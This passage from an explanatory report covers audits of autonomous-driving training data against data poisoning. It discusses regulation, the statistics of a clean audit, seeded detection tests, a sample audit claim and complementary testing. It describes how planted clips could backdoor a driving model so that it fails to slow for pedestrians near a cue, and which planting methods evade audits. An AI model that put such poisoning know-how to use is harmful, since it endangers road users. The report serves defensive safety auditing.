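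The central test in the January draft is that a system must not create unreasonable danger and must drive "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). UN News (2026) adds that manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product and must show that their virtual tests are credible. In *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), published by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer could therefore offer a data audit as evidence, but would have to justify how much weight it deserves.

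Regulators are still working out what to require of AI specifically. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed a process for deciding whether end-to-end systems, in which one model does the entire driving task, need their own requirements. The Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover the data life cycle, model development and change control. The group responsible for the regulation expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029.

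The Dutch proposal could make data audits considerably more important. It would rely on the manufacturer's own processes instead of requiring a new approval for each model update. A model trained on planted clips that arrived after the first approval might then reach the road without an outside body testing it, so the manufacturer's data checks would have to be good. By contrast, another UN document, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment.

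| Place | Binding | Guidance or proposals |
|---|---|---|
| UN agreement | Regulations 155 on cybersecurity and 156 on software updates, in countries that apply them | Draft regulation 185 until it takes effect, and the Dutch and Japanese proposals |
| EU | Approval rules for automated driving systems | Draft standard prEN 18282 |
| UK | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages | BSI's guide to ISO/PAS 8800 |
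| US | Federal vehicle-safety standards and crash-reporting orders | Federal guidance on automated driving |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning among the attacks that high-risk AI must withstand, but most of its high-risk duties apply to vehicles only indirectly, because the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

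Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Like the UN test, this standard describes how the car should perform but doesn't specify how the developer should examine its data.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, without government approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and data governance among the possible chapters. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. NHTSA also asked for views on a parallel UN technical regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, to help form the US position, but the request creates no duty for manufacturers.

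### Measuring how much an audit would find

An audit that reports "no anomalies found" may have examined a clean dataset, or it may have been unable to find the planted clips. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the dataset contains a planted group, and d the probability that the audit would find such a group. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that a group is there is:

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

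Suppose π is 10%. A clean result from an audit that finds 95% of planted groups reduces the probability to about 0.6%, while one from an audit that finds 10% of them reduces it only to about 9%. Both audits could produce the same one-line report. The value of d also has to account for the human investigation, because an audit fails if the software flags the planted clips and a person then dismisses them as a safety test.

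Seeding is a direct way to measure d. Someone hides groups of harmless clips in a copy of the dataset, and the auditor runs the full audit without knowing where they are. Airport security uses the same idea when it adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Neill's simulated disease outbreaks, described earlier, served much the same purpose.

A seeded test for driving data could work as follows:

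1. The developer records a hash of every file in the dataset and makes a separate copy for the test.
2. A person outside the audit team creates groups of 100 clips that teach a harmless oddity, such as passing red vans 20 centimetres further away than other vans. Some groups consist of edited copies, and others show scenes filmed separately.
3. That person keeps a sealed list of the seeded clips' hashes. The files themselves carry no mark, because the audit software might detect the mark instead of the pattern.
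4. The auditor runs every test and investigates every flag as usual.
5. The person with the list counts the groups that the audit found and that the investigators did not clear.
6. The developer deletes the test copy and checks the hashes of the training set to make sure that no seeded clip has entered it.

The oddity has to be safe in case a clip ends up in the training data. Needless braking would be a poor choice because unexpected stops can cause rear-end collisions, as Hawkins notes.

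Finding every seeded group does not prove that d is 100%. If the audit finds all n groups, the lowest value of d that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies:

dⁿ = 0.05

Finding all ten seeded groups supports a claimed detection rate of only 74%. To claim 95%, the audit has to find 59 of 59 groups, 92 of 93, or 122 of 124.

Suppose the team seeds 60 groups of each of four kinds, every group with 100 clips. The results might be:

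| How the group was made | Found out of 60 | Detection rate the team can claim | Probability of such a group after a clean audit, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited copies of a dozen recordings | 60 | 95% | under 1% |
| Separate scenes, uploaded in one night | 58 | 90% | about 1% |
| Separate scenes, spread over a year, from one supplier | 41 | 57% | about 5% |
| Separate scenes, spread over a year and all suppliers | 9 | 8% | about 9% |

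The audit found 168 of the 240 groups, or 70%, but this average would be misleading in a safety case because an attacker who knew how the audit worked would choose the last method. The team should report the rate for each method separately and state that the audit offers almost no protection against the last one.

The team should also avoid hiding all 240 groups in one copy. The groups would add 24,000 clips, enough to distort the expected counts for some scenes. The alarms they raised would also loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg limits, making each group easier to find than a real attacker's, which would probably be alone. Running 24 tests with ten groups each would reduce both problems but give the investigators more work.

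Seeded tests show only how well an audit detects the kinds of group that someone thought to create. An auditor who helps design the tests may, even unintentionally, choose groups that the audit detects well. A separate security team should design the tests and add new kinds of group when researchers publish new attacks.

### An audit claim for the running example

After the investigation described earlier, the developer puts the 250 suspicious dusk clips in quarantine and freezes the remaining 9,999,750 for training. A usable audit claim for that dataset might read:

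| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Apart from the unresolved cluster below, the audit found no unexplained group of 100 or more clips. |
| Scope | The claim covers the video, movement logs, labels and sampling weights of the 9,999,750 clips in the attached list of hashes. It does not cover pretrained networks or the training program. |
| Tests | The auditor searched for near-copies, excess counts, unusual timing, low variation and clusters in network features, within groups of similar scenes where the test required it. |
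| Detection rate | In seeded tests with groups of 100, the audit found at least 95% of groups made from copies, 90% of separate scenes uploaded in one night, 57% of those spread over a year from one supplier, and 8% of those spread over all suppliers. Each figure is a lower limit at 95% confidence. |
| Unresolved clusters | The 250 dusk clips are in quarantine. Another 180 clips from one van remain in the training set although their original files are missing. The car brakes correctly in all of them, and removing them had no measurable effect on the model. |
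| Independence | The auditor took no part in collecting the data or training the model, and reports to the head of safety. A separate team made the seeded groups. |
| New audit | The developer must repeat the audit before training on a changed dataset. It must also repeat it after a server break-in, the discovery of a false supplier record, or an unexplained failure to slow down for a pedestrian. |

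The list of hashes ties the claim to one exact set of clips. Changes to labels or sampling weights count as changes to the dataset, even if no clips are added or removed. After a small update, the auditor may only need to compare the new clips with the old ones, but has to examine both together, because an attacker could add 50 clips before the audit and 50 after it.

The figure of 100 in the claim is also only the smallest group tested, and a smaller group could still be harmful. If retraining experiments showed that 40 clips could stop the car from slowing down, the developer would need new seeded tests with groups of 40, and the detection rates would probably be lower. The safety case would then have to rely more on tests of the model.

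An outside auditor may still lack independence. A company that wants to be hired for the next audit has a reason to avoid unfavorable findings, and an auditor who receives only the files the data team selects can miss whatever the team left out. Hawkins applies a similar principle of independence to the road-sign detector by having people outside the development team create its test data.

### What other checks have to cover

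The audit covers only the frozen dataset, but an attacker can also interfere during training. Someone with access to the training program could make it load different files, count certain clips ten times or reward the model for keeping its speed, all without changing the audited dataset. The developer can reduce this risk by having the program log the hash and weight of every clip it reads, and asking a second team to rerun randomly chosen parts of the training, as SciCheck does.

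An audit of the developer's own data also cannot check the data behind a pretrained network. The developer in Hawkins's example saves time by starting from a network that an autonomous truck had used. If someone had planted data in that network's training set, an audit of the 52,000 road-sign images could not find it. The developer would need records of how the earlier network was made, and would still have to test the finished model for faults that the records do not reveal.

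| What the data audit leaves open | Main check |
|---|---|
| The training program uses other files or weights | Logs from the program and independent reruns |
| A pretrained network already contains a fault | Records of its training, and tests of the finished model |
| A harmful group is too small or too well disguised | Simulated scenes and track tests with a dummy |
| Someone edits the model after testing | A comparison of the hash of the model in the car with the hash of the tested one |
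| A fault appears only with a cue that no tester considered | Road tests and monitoring of cars in use |

Simulation can test a dangerous scene thousands of times without putting anyone at risk. If the car slows down in all of about 3,000 independent runs, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such scenes. But if the cue were a blue stripe on a van, as in the earlier example, 3,000 runs with plain vans would not trigger the failure. Testers should therefore vary colours, markings, clothing and light well beyond what seems relevant.

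Road tests include details that no simulator designer thought of, but they are slow. In the earlier example, a fleet driving on streets with parked vans met a person stepping out between vans once every two hours. At that rate, 3,000 such events would take 6,000 hours of driving. If one event in 1,000 included a blue-striped van, the test cars would meet the cue about three times, and a safety driver might brake each time before anyone saw what the car would have done.

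Customers' cars cover far more ground. If 10,000 of them each spent an hour a day on such streets, together they would meet the cue about five times a day. Monitoring could reveal a pattern within weeks, but only after the cars had failed to slow down for real people, so it cannot replace the earlier tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the parallel UN technical regulation similarly requires virtual, track and road tests before approval and monitoring afterwards.

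Monitoring works better if it counts near misses as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission presentation on warning measures that were tested on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Neither result shows how well the measures would detect a car that fails to slow down for pedestrians, but a developer could look for streets or objects that keep appearing in near misses. If blue-striped vans kept appearing, the auditor could return to the training data and test for that pattern alone.
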